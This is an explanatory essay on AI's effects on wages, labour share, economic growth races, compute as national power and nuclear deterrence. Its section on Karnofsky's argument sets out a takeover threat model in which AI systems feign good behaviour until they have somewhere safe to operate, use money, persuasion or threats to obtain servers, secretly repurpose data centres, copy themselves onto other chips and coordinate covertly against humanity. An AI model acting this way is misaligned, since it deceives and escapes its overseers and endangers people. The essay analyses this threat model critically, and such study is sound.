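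The evidence for this floor is suggestive. IKEA's chatbot was handling about 47% of customer inquiries within two years of its launch in 2021, and the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote design consultants. In an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to get the right answer on a task that required them to combine an executive's interview with company data. Both cases show where AI fell short in the early 2020s, but not that the limit is fixed. Wong's floor also holds only if AI has no first-hand skill at all. If robots, sensors or millions of conversations with patients gave AI even a little of it, cheap enough compute would eventually undercut people at these tasks as well. Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute is enough for every task, while Wong holds that for some tasks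 no amount is enough.

Two centuries of automation seem to support the view that people will stay economically important. The economist David Ricardo came to fear that machines would leave workers without jobs. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that Ricardo was right about the jobs machines would take but missed that people would spend the savings on services, which created new work. About 60% of income still goes to wages. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, replied on the same programme that every product so far has needed some human labour. Even for American computers and electronics, about half of the value goes to labour once the suppliers of parts and machines are counted. The historical record is therefore weak evidence about goods made without any human labour, from raw materials to finished product.

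*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) estimates how new kinds of human work could affect the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. The share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks, and dips before settling at about 60% if new tasks fully balance the automated ones. But the simulation assumes that the new tasks go to people, and AI that can learn any job could learn a new one as soon as it appears.

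### Higher pay from a smaller share

The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour of work:

w = λ × (Y/L).

If automation cuts the labour share λ from 60% to 54%, wages still rise as long as output per hour grows by more than a ninth. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per hour of work. Automation that reduces the labour share raises wages while the share is above this wage-maximising level, and lowers them once it is below.

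In the simplest version of their formula,

w = λ × A × k^(1−λ),

where A is the level of technology and k is capital per hour of work. The wage peaks when λ equals 1/ln k. With $100 of capital per hour, that is about 22%. If automation cut the labour share from 60% to 22%, the wage would double. At a share of 10%, the wage would still be two thirds above its starting point, but at 1% it would be only a quarter of what it was at the start.

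Autor and Kausik fitted a fuller version to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019, and for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to about 2021. They estimate that the labour share in all twelve countries was above the level that would maximise wages. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage, and the falling share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth over the period. In the other eleven countries as a group, the share rose slightly, which they estimate held back wage growth by about 6%.

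The estimates are less secure than the theorem because they depend on the unit used to measure capital, in this case dollars or euros. In the simple formula, counting capital in thousands of dollars changes k from 100 to 0.1, and the wage is then highest when labour gets all the income. Autor and Kausik also assume that firms compete. If the labour share falls because a few firms gain the power to raise prices or hold down pay, they would expect wages to fall too. The average wage can also rise while many workers' pay falls.

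The strength of this mechanism depends on how closely AI substitutes for people. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an expansion of AI while the stock of ordinary physical capital stays the same. The labour share falls if the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is above 1. Wages fall only if it is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. If α is 0.3, that threshold is about 3.3, so with an elasticity of 2, more AI would raise wages while lowering the labour share.

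When AI can replace people in every job, the elasticity is effectively infinite, far above either threshold. More AI then lowers wages unless physical capital or technology keeps up, which is the near-term danger in Barnett's forecast. Wages can therefore keep rising through many upgrades while labour's share of income shrinks, but only as long as some work still requires people. This pattern sets no minimum for the labour share and can't guarantee wages after AGI.

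### When AI takes over the hopeless cases

People's pay can also rise when AI gets better at the things people do best. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) shows how this can happen when an AI tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person.

A help desk might use an AI to answer customers' questions and refer the ones it can't solve to an engineer. Solving a problem takes knowledge of both the manuals, which the AI knows better, and the customer's circumstances, which the engineer understands better. Both have to try a problem to find out whether they can solve it, and an engineer's failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. Because chips are plentiful and engineers are scarce, competition between firms gives the engineers all the extra value the arrangement creates. Their wage then equals the chance that they succeed where the AI has failed.

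The first row of the table uses proportions from a proof by Ide and Talamàs, and the other two rows show the results of two possible upgrades to the AI. In both upgrades, the AI gets better at understanding customers and can solve ten of the 20 problems that only the engineer could solve before. The upgrades differ in how many problems the AI also solves that neither it nor the engineer could solve before.

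| Out of 100 problems | Solved by the AI | Referred to engineers | Solved by engineers | Engineers' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 40 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| AI takes 10 of the engineers' problems and 24 hopeless ones | 74 | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| AI takes 10 of the engineers' problems and 18 hopeless ones | 68 | 32 | 10 | 31% |

In the second row, engineers earn more even though only half as many problems need them. They waste less time on hopeless cases, and each engineer handles the failures of almost four AIs instead of fewer than two. In the third row, the AI clears away fewer hopeless cases, and pay falls. As AI improves, pay may fall at one step and rise at the next.

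By contrast, improving the AI's stronger side, its knowledge of the manuals, can only help the engineer, because the extra problems it solves are ones the engineer would have failed at anyway.

The engineer's pay rises with the AI's understanding of customers only if the two work together poorly. If the engineer could build on the AI's partial work, combining its grasp of the manuals with a better sense of the customer, the two could have solved many of the hopeless cases together. Every problem the AI took over would then be one where the engineer had been useful, so pay would fall. Ide and Talamàs add that better teamwork raises pay when the AI's abilities stay the same.

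These results also complicate the test of whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. At the help desk, the team's lead over the AI shrinks from 20 problems to ten in both upgrades, but pay rises in one and falls in the other, so a shrinking lead doesn't prove that an hour of human work is worth less. Working out the wage requires dividing the lead by the AI's failure rate.

The mechanism works only while AI is worse than people at something. Once AI understands customers as well as the engineer does, it no longer refers any problems that the engineer could solve. In the model, the engineer can still take on new problems alone and solve 30 in 100, but this assumes there are always more problems to solve at the same price. If chips are scarcer than engineers, the gains go to the owners of the chips. The effect can therefore soften the transition, or even raise pay for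 part of it, but it only delays people's loss of economic importance.

### Checking the machines' work

In the falling-cost example, each hour's worth of AI work needs six minutes of human checking, which costs $5. As the AI gets cheaper, checking takes up a larger share of the firm's spending on the work, reaching 97% by the fifth year, which is the Baumol effect within a single job.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the idea to the whole economy. More compute and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result falls more slowly, because checking takes human time and experience, and sometimes years of waiting for the outcome. Chatbots and image generators spread early partly because users can judge their output in seconds. As AI takes on longer and riskier projects, the gap between what it can do and what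 people can afford to check widens. Human checking then limits how much useful work the economy gets out of AI. Catalini and colleagues expect the rewards to go to people who can verify AI's work and to those who accept liability when it goes wrong.

Human checking can account for a high share of the cost of work and still provide few jobs. If checking an hour of AI work takes six minutes, one checker can cover what ten people used to produce. The occupation will then employ as many people as before only if customers want ten times as much of the work.

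Catalini and colleagues themselves think that this role for people is unstable. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, so firms that automate those parts stop training the next generation of checkers. A shortage of trained people could raise the pay of those who remain for a time, but these experienced staff are also turning their judgment into training data for the systems that will replace them. Firms may also skip the checks, because a firm can profit from releasing unverified work if it keeps the savings while others bear much of the damage from hidden errors.

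Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since two systems with similar training are likely to miss the same errors. That is a good reason to keep people involved now, but it holds only while AI systems share blind spots that people lack. Some work doesn't need a human judge, because a program can verify a formal proof or run tests on computer code. Accepting liability isn't secure work for people either. Whoever insures an AI's output needs enough money to pay for its mistakes, so much of the reward would go to the owners of capital.

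Checking the work of machines therefore keeps people economically important only until machines can check each other reliably and cheaply. People will keep this role permanently only if laws require or customers demand a human judge, regardless of what machines can do.

### Customers who want a person

In some jobs, customers value the human involvement itself, which an AI can't provide even if it matches everything a barista does. Imas calls such work the relational sector. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then concluded that this was a mistake. The company brought back ceramic cups and handwritten notes, and is hiring more baristas per shop.

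In Imas's view, relational work can be just part of a job. AI could take over a doctor's paperwork and calls to drug companies, while patients still paid extra to hear a diagnosis from a person. Imas and his colleagues tested the preference for human work by asking people to pay real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, people paid much more if they thought a person had made it than if they thought an AI had. When there were 500 copies, they paid much less for the human-made print but about the same for the AI-made one. Imas told Patel that buyers value a connection with the artist, which mass production weakens. This is also his answer to the comparison with horses, since passengers cared about getting somewhere, and a car did that at least as well as a horse.

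Better AI doesn't by itself remove this preference, so the preference could provide a permanent floor. Restrepo's model rules it out by assumption. Shulman thinks most people would give up the preference once they saw the alternative. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he considers the claim that parents will never accept a robot nanny. He describes a robot that would cost almost nothing, be available day and night, give each child constant attention, and draw on experience with millions of children. It would be funnier and more patient than the best human nanny, would never harm the child, and could provide expert medical care in an emergency.

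Shulman also argues that if incomes are roughly equal, buying an hour of someone's work means doing about an hour of work oneself. Parents who wanted 40 hours of human childcare a week would have to work about 40 hours for someone else, perhaps looking after that person's children. Few would do that to get worse care for their own. He says billionaires could hire each other as waiters, but they don't spend their fortunes that way.

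This argument is weaker when incomes are unequal. If a few people own most of the machines, they can afford to pay others to cook, teach and perform for them, and people who own little have good reason to accept. The taste for human service would therefore keep more people in work in an unequal society than in an equal one. The argument is also weaker for performers, who can serve many customers at once, so a thousand listeners need not each work an hour to pay for a one-hour concert. Judging by the art-print experiment, however, people pay less for a human touch that they share with hundreds of others.

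Trammell doubts that human service would keep a large share of total spending. He imagines an economist in Mongolia centuries ago who predicts that people will soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they want, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. But inventors gave people a vast range of new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell thinks machines will most likely keep producing new kinds of goods, though he told Patel that it could go either way. In the example of the shirts and lessons, new goods push the economy towards the right-hand column.

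Saving could also make people less important to the economy. People who never tire of what machines can make for them have more reason to save and reinvest, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth, and their spending would employ few people. Imas replies that if most people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, returns on investment would fall, and the rich would then save less and consume more. He doesn't predict which effect will be larger, because for most kinds of work nobody has measured the extra amount customers would pay to keep a person involved.

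People's preference for human service is the most plausible source of a permanent floor under human pay. That preference would have to last as AI improves and people grow up with it. Even then, it could support the pay of people who provide such services while their share of a much larger economy shrinks to very little.

### Slow organisations

New technology also has to fit into firms, laws and professions that change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

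The main example for this view is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI cut the search to a week, patients would get the drug after about eight years instead of twelve. Until trials change, speeding up the search further would save at most another week, and the people who run the trials would remain essential.

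Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. If the gap persists, people will keep doing much of the work inside firms for longer than test scores suggest.

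This is a reason to expect a delay, which Kapoor and colleagues want to shorten where they can. They treat each bottleneck as something to study and perhaps reform, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. The delay depends on institutions that change more slowly than AI improves and can survive doing so. Hospitals and courts face little competition from rivals that change faster, but most firms do face such competition.

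Shulman expects competition to wear down the resistance. Managers earn high salaries and their decisions affect everything a firm does, so replacing them with better AI would be especially profitable. A law might require a person to make certain decisions, but that person could sign whatever the AI recommended, much as chief executives already sign work prepared by their staff. He told 80,000 Hours that the incentive to let AI run a business would be very strong if it raised shareholders' returns or saved the business from bankruptcy. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that cautious firms would follow once bolder ones had shown that it worked. Trammell similarly describes licensing rules and the reluctance to let AI act as judge or legislator as transitional barriers, because political systems run by AI would tend to outcompete the others if they were much more efficient.

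People may eventually be hard to fit into AI organisations, just as AI is now hard to fit into human ones. At present, a firm may refuse to automate nine tenths of a job if the AI's lower quality would spoil the whole product. Trammell pointed out to Patel that the same reasoning could one day exclude people from the last tenth, because they would reduce the speed or quality of everything the AI did. Patel imagines production lines where AIs think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms that people can't read. Even if a person still had a comparative advantage at some task, slowing everything down to include them could lose more value than their work added.

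## The view that an AI lead grows into military dominance

A firm that slows its AI down to keep people involved may lose customers to a faster rival, and a state that does the same could lose its ability to defend itself. Some researchers argue that a lead in AI would keep growing until its holder could dictate terms to everyone else. The holder could be one state, or AI systems that no longer served the people who built them.

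### From compute to armed force

AI could strengthen a state's forces by speeding up weapons research, planning operations, breaking into computer systems and running the factories that make weapons.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior American security officials, illustrates faster research with the example of submarine detection. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, navies would have sensors by 2040 that they would otherwise expect around 2130. The last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which depend on staying hidden, would not yet have gone on its first patrol. But someone would still have to build the sensors and test them at sea, and AI may speed up that work much less than it speeds up theory.

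Better planning could bring sudden gains. A supply plan might look good for five steps and fail at the sixth. A planner who looks only five steps ahead falls into this trap, while one who looks six steps ahead avoids it and can set similar traps for others. Pruet and colleagues infer that extra compute could make little difference to a campaign until it extends planning past the depth of a typical trap, when it could make a large difference.

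Many copies of an AI can search software for security holes in parallel, so a state with more compute can search more software. AI might also uncover a rival's secret techniques without breaking into its systems, by working them out from mathematics or physics alone. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, a way to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret, but outside researchers found it too years later.

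Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War was only a few decades ahead of Iraq in technology, yet Iraq's casualties were hundreds of times the coalition's, or more. He attributes much of that difference to guided weapons. Factories run by robots could make such weapons in far greater quantities. Drones that need no human operator could be as small as insects, and Shulman imagines hundreds or thousands of them for every person on Earth. He thinks an AI leader with such forces might disarm a rival, even a nuclear one, with few deaths on either side.

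### Outgrowing a rival

The leader in AI might not need to fight. Today a new factory is of little use without people to staff it, so the size of the workforce limits growth. Shulman argues that once robots and AI can do all the work, industry can multiply like a population of insects until it runs short of energy or materials. The world economy now takes about 15 years to double, and he expects an automated one to double in months.

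His evidence is how quickly the parts could recoup what it takes to make them. An H100 chip costs about $30,000, and an AI that earned $100 an hour on it would cover that in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous work. The chipmaker TSMC had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and took in $70 billion that year. The best solar panels return the energy used to make them within a year. These figures overstate the case, because AI's hourly earnings would fall as AI became abundant. The slowest essential part also limits growth. If power stations take two years to build, an economy that needs more of them can't keep doubling every three months.

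Suppose two economies start at the same size. The first automates at full speed and doubles every three months. The second automates more slowly for safety and doubles once a year, which is still far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

| Years | Fast economy | Cautious economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 8 | 512 |

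If two economies start at the same size and double every a and b years, the first will be 2^(t/a − t/b) times as large as the second after t years. After three years, the fast economy could spend 1% of its output on weapons, and that would be five times the cautious country's entire output. If the cautious country switched to full speed after two years, its rival would remain 64 times as large for as long as both grew at the same rate.

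The faster other economies grow, the further a country falls behind during a delay. At today's pace, a country that stops growing for a year falls about 5% behind. If other economies doubled every month, it would fall behind by a factor of 4,096.

Shulman therefore expects strong pressure on countries that hold back. Many countries restrict nuclear power, and they give up some cheap electricity but can still defend themselves. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so every great power either built them or found an ally that had them. He thinks automated industry would matter to a country's security much as those weapons do, and would also make the country rich. Even people who welcome growth might prefer the economy to double every year instead of every month, but he argues that all the great powers would have to agree to the slower pace.

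Shulman argues that the leader could keep its advantage by taking resources before it runs into physical limits, the point at which a late starter could normally hope to catch up. Most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth falls on oceans and Antarctica, outside any state's territory, and no state owns the Moon or the asteroids. If self-copying machines loyal to the leader reached these places first, rivals with equally good technology would still have less energy and material, perhaps permanently.

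In this example, one side chooses to grow more slowly. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, explains how a lead could widen even if neither side holds back. When output pays for more AI workers, and they produce more output, growth itself speeds up, and the larger economy speeds up sooner. Davidson uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k sets the pace. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%. When the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only two and a half times, and the ratio between them has gone from 1.5 to 6. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, the ratio is about 51. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

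To outgrow everyone else, the leader would need more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Davidson regards the spread of technology as the most serious objection. Copying a robot is much easier than inventing one. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories in countries such as Germany, which already have the machines and the workers. New kinds of robots might then come mostly from outside the United States. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter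 on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, since no person would know the secrets. But a rival could still learn how a robot works by buying one and taking it apart.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Whether a lead grows or fades depends on whether the forces that widen it are stronger than those that help others catch up. Sytsma (2026) models both together in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up.

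The model follows a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc, and tracks four gaps between them:

- The technology gap is the difference in how productive their AI and other methods are.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI they put to work.
- The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and power available to run it.
- The capital gap is the difference in ordinary factories and equipment per person.

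Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. After any initial head start has worn off, three of the gaps change as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The coefficient β measures how much a country learns from using AI, ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and μ measures how much of a higher income goes into chips and data centres. The λ terms describe how each gap would change on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks, as when a follower copies the leader's technology. A positive λx means that a lead in technology grows on its own, for instance because better AI does better AI research. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

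If the leader has too little hardware to run the AI it wants to use, it deploys AI more slowly and learns only from the AI it can run.

The income gap is 30% of the capital gap plus 70% of the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. If investors respond at once, the capital gap grows to match that sum, and the leader gets the full benefit of its lead immediately. If they respond slowly, part of the benefit comes later, but when hardware is plentiful, this delay can't stop a lead that is already reinforcing itself.

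Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that both the technology and deployment gaps would fade if left alone. The lead still grows if

βρ > λx × λz.

The left side is the strength of the feedback loop in which using AI improves it and improving it leads to wider use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. In one example, both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the right side is 0.04. The leader starts 65% richer, half of its lead (in logarithms) comes from technology and half from deployment, and investors respond at once.

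| β and ρ | βρ | Leader's income after 20 years, compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 0.01 | 1.07 times |
| 0.2 each | 0.04 | 1.65 times |
| 0.3 each | 0.09 | 40 times |

A modest change in how much each side learns from using AI separates near-equality from overwhelming dominance.

When hardware is scarce, the condition becomes βμ > λx × (λh + μ). The leader spends its extra income on chips and uses them to run more AI, which improves its technology. A chip shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the follower has less money to build up its own supply.

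### Four thousand simulated contests

Nobody knows the values of most of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and drew each uncertain value at random from a wide range. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investors responded either quickly or slowly, with 500 runs for each of the eight combinations.

| Head start and investment | Follower catches up | Lead grows, but less than 100-fold after 20 years | Leader at least 100 times as rich |
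|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months, fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months, slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months, fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| All eight settings | 21% | 28% | 51% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the follower catches up, but it makes a runaway lead more extreme. In the middle group, leaders were on average only about 30% richer than their followers after 20 years.

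The 51% in the bottom row depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so reading it as the chance of overwhelming dominance would be a mistake. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs had a positive value, which in this model always makes the lead grow. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. From the range of the draws, I estimate that the chance of reaching such a gap is nearly four in five when λx is positive and only about one in 18 when it is negative.

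The main result therefore depends on whether a lead in AI research helps the leader extend it. The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a rough estimate that automation would make software progress four times as fast, reduced by assumed amounts because only part of that progress matters to the wider economy and rivals copy some of it. Sytsma has no historical data for β or ρ either, and lets both range from 0 to 1. The model also assumes that followers don't copy faster as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that if they did, a runaway gap would level off at a very large size.

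### Acting early or late

Sytsma then took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. Under "denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of new capacity. Under "containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through certification rules and bans on government purchases. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold for the full 20 years.

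| Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, technology lead fades if left alone | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, technology lead fades if left alone | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Denial, technology lead feeds on itself | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Containment, technology lead feeds on itself | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Sytsma concludes that when a country acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. The results support this when a technology lead helps the leader extend it further. In that case, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it begins early, twice as many as if it begins at a fivefold gap. When the lead would fade by itself, how forcefully the country acts matters at least as much as when it acts. Strong denial then works almost as well if it starts somewhat later, and it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

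In the simulation, the follower can impose these policies no matter how poor it has become. In reality, a country with a fifth of its rival's income could cut off the rival's chips only if it controlled a chokepoint in their supply. The best-known export controls on AI chips come from the United States, which is ahead.

The model also assumes that AI can replace people at every task. Sytsma shows that if people remain important to production, putting more AI to work adds less to income, which weakens the feedback but doesn't rule out a runaway lead. The model further assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, with no accidents, misuse or loss of control. It leaves out trade between the two sides and the possibility that allies might join the follower.

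An economic lead of this kind would make an arms race hopeless for the follower. A leader a hundred times as rich that spent 2% of its income on its armed forces would be spending twice the follower's entire income. But Sytsma doesn't claim that the lead would bring military dominance, which would also depend on deterrence, institutions and political choices.

### Compute as a source of national power

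In Sytsma's model, a country benefits only from the AI systems it runs. Training a model once is not enough, so the compute available for inference could become a national resource like oil or steel. Pruet and colleagues ask, but don't claim to know, whether a country with ten times as much AI compute as its adversary could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace.

Some of the evidence from Pruet and colleagues suggests that an AI lead could grow into military dominance. The developers that spent the most on compute have usually been the first to reach new levels of ability. A model's abilities in mathematics, programming and writing have also tended to improve together, so a developer that is first in one may also be first in others. But several groups have stayed close behind the leaders, helped by better algorithms. In February 2026 the United States had more than five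 million AI chips, enough to produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. The researchers saw no sign that output on this scale had yet changed the foundations of national power.

Ten times as much compute does not necessarily lead to ten times as many discoveries. Under Tadepalli's formula, if AI can do only half the tasks in weapons research, even unlimited compute would produce at most about a sixfold gain. The gain would be much larger if AI could do nearly all of them.

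Who can compete depends on how much compute the important abilities require. Only the United States and perhaps China could reach them if they require far more than anyone has yet used, but if they require little, small groups could build dangerous weapons too. A small lead brings a small advantage if AI improves gradually with compute, but could be decisive if its abilities jump. A state that expected such a jump might be tempted to strike first.

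Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that governments could track. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use the country's compute for national purposes and its availability for those purposes. If one country has five times as many chips as another but needs six months to redirect them, while the other needs a week, the country with fewer chips will have more compute to use in a month-long crisis.

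This delay could matter greatly for the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of those chips serve customers, so the government would need a way to take them over or buy time on them. OpenAI benefits if governments see compute as vital to national security, but its proposed measures shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, because they would help test that idea.

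### AI systems against humanity

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drops Sytsma's assumption that AI reliably serves its operators. He argues that AI systems could defeat humanity through numbers alone, even if they were no cleverer than skilled people. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence that could out-plan people, manipulate them and invent overwhelming weapons.

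Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely. Training such a system takes far more compute than running it, so a developer that has just finished training one can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. He supposes that training takes 10^30 operations and that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. The compute used for training would then be enough for 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million copies running for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips.

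No developer could yet carry out that training run in a reasonable time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with OpenAI perhaps slightly ahead. At the operating speed used earlier for an H100, two million of them would take about eight years to perform 10^30 operations.

Dividing existing compute by the compute each copy needs updates the estimate more directly. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second is a tenth of the central estimate in the report he relied on, so the table also shows higher values.

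| Chips | H100-equivalents | Copies at 10^14 operations a second | Copies at 10^15 | Copies at 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading developer, end of 2025 | 2 million | 40 million | 4 million | 400,000 |
| World, March 2026 | 20.2 million | 400 million | 40 million | 4 million |
| World, December 2027, forecast | 100 million | 2 billion | 200 million | 20 million |

The bottom row uses a 2025 forecast from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which may be too low. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the count in the bottom row would be about 160 million. All these counts assume that chips run at full speed and do nothing else, so real numbers would be lower.

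On the central estimate, all the AI chips in the world in March 2026 could run about 40 million copies. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 170 million people with 40-hour weeks, or about 3% of the world's working-age population. That workforce would be far too small to outnumber humanity, but several times the size of all the world's armies combined. With Karnofsky's lower figure for the compute each copy needs, the copies would do the work of about 1.7 billion people. His argument therefore already holds in theory if human-level AI takes little compute to run. Otherwise, it would hold only after several more years of growth in compute.

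Karnofsky argues that switching the machines off might not work, because the AIs would behave well until they had somewhere safe to operate. They might use money, persuasion or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or pretend to do a company's work while using its data centre for their own plans. From there they could make money, design weapons and build robots that they secretly controlled. If people ran only a few AIs, one that escaped could copy itself onto the many chips doing other work.

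Because chips are concentrated in a few companies, a shutdown would be easier if people noticed the danger in time. But the AIs wouldn't need most of the chips. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run an AI, 1% of the world's chips in March 2026 could run four million copies.

### Would the AIs act together?

Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he explicitly sets aside whether or why they would. The danger he describes depends on this assumption. People would be in serious trouble if 400 million copies all turned against them, but if half stayed loyal, humanity would have 200 million skilled allies against an equal number of opponents.

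Some people object that no single group could take over because rival companies and governments would each have their own AI. Karnofsky answers that the outcome depends on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans. But this holds only if AIs side with each other against humans. Two systems built by rival companies might have quite different goals, and each might gain more from helping its owner than from joining the other.

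A conspiracy would also have to stay secret. If each AI invited to join had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others, a plot that needed 10,000 AIs would go unreported less than once in 20,000 attempts.

Copies of the same model, however, would tend to make the same choice when given the same information, so nearly all might join or nearly all might refuse. They could also recognise a common interest without exchanging many messages. Coordination is therefore much easier to imagine among millions of copies of one model than among models from competing developers. But copies can still conflict if each pursues its own user's task.

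Competition between states could make the dangerous case more likely. A government that fears being outgrown has good reason to put its best model in charge of as many factories, networks and weapons as it can, and all of them would then depend on copies of one model.

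## The view that deterrence, politics and slow adoption limit military dominance

A country a hundred times as rich as its rival, like the leading countries in Sytsma's simulations, could outspend that rival on every kind of weapon but still could not safely invade if the rival could destroy a few of its cities. Many scholars of war doubt that a lead in AI would remove this threat. They add that armies often win battles without achieving their governments' goals, and can take years to learn to use new technology.

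### Why a weak state can deter a strong one

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack for it to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon argues that this capability will remain important. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In his view, nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army.

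North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States. Its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, whereas without them it would need a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. The United States has a much larger arsenal but hasn't been able to make North Korea stop building more weapons.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with more at stake can outbid a stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

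This logic applies to a state's vital interests but to little else. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country seize disputed land of minor importance, or defeat an opponent that, like most countries, has no nuclear weapons, just as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

An attacker that wants to escape retaliation must be able to stop each warhead with near certainty. Suppose it has the same independent chance p of stopping each of the defender's n warheads, either by destroying it on the ground or by shooting it down. The chance that none gets through is then p^n.

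| Chance of stopping each warhead | None of 60 gets through | None of 600 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | Almost never |
| 99% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 55% |

Fearon's main objection to a first strike is that nobody could know which row applied. The attack would depend on thousands of steps going right at once, and no one can rehearse it against a real enemy. A leader who believed the bottom row would expect a 6% risk of losing at least one city to a state with 60 warheads, but if the middle row were correct, the risk would be 45%. The outcomes for individual warheads wouldn't be independent either, since one mistaken assumption could let many through.

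### How AI might expose hidden weapons

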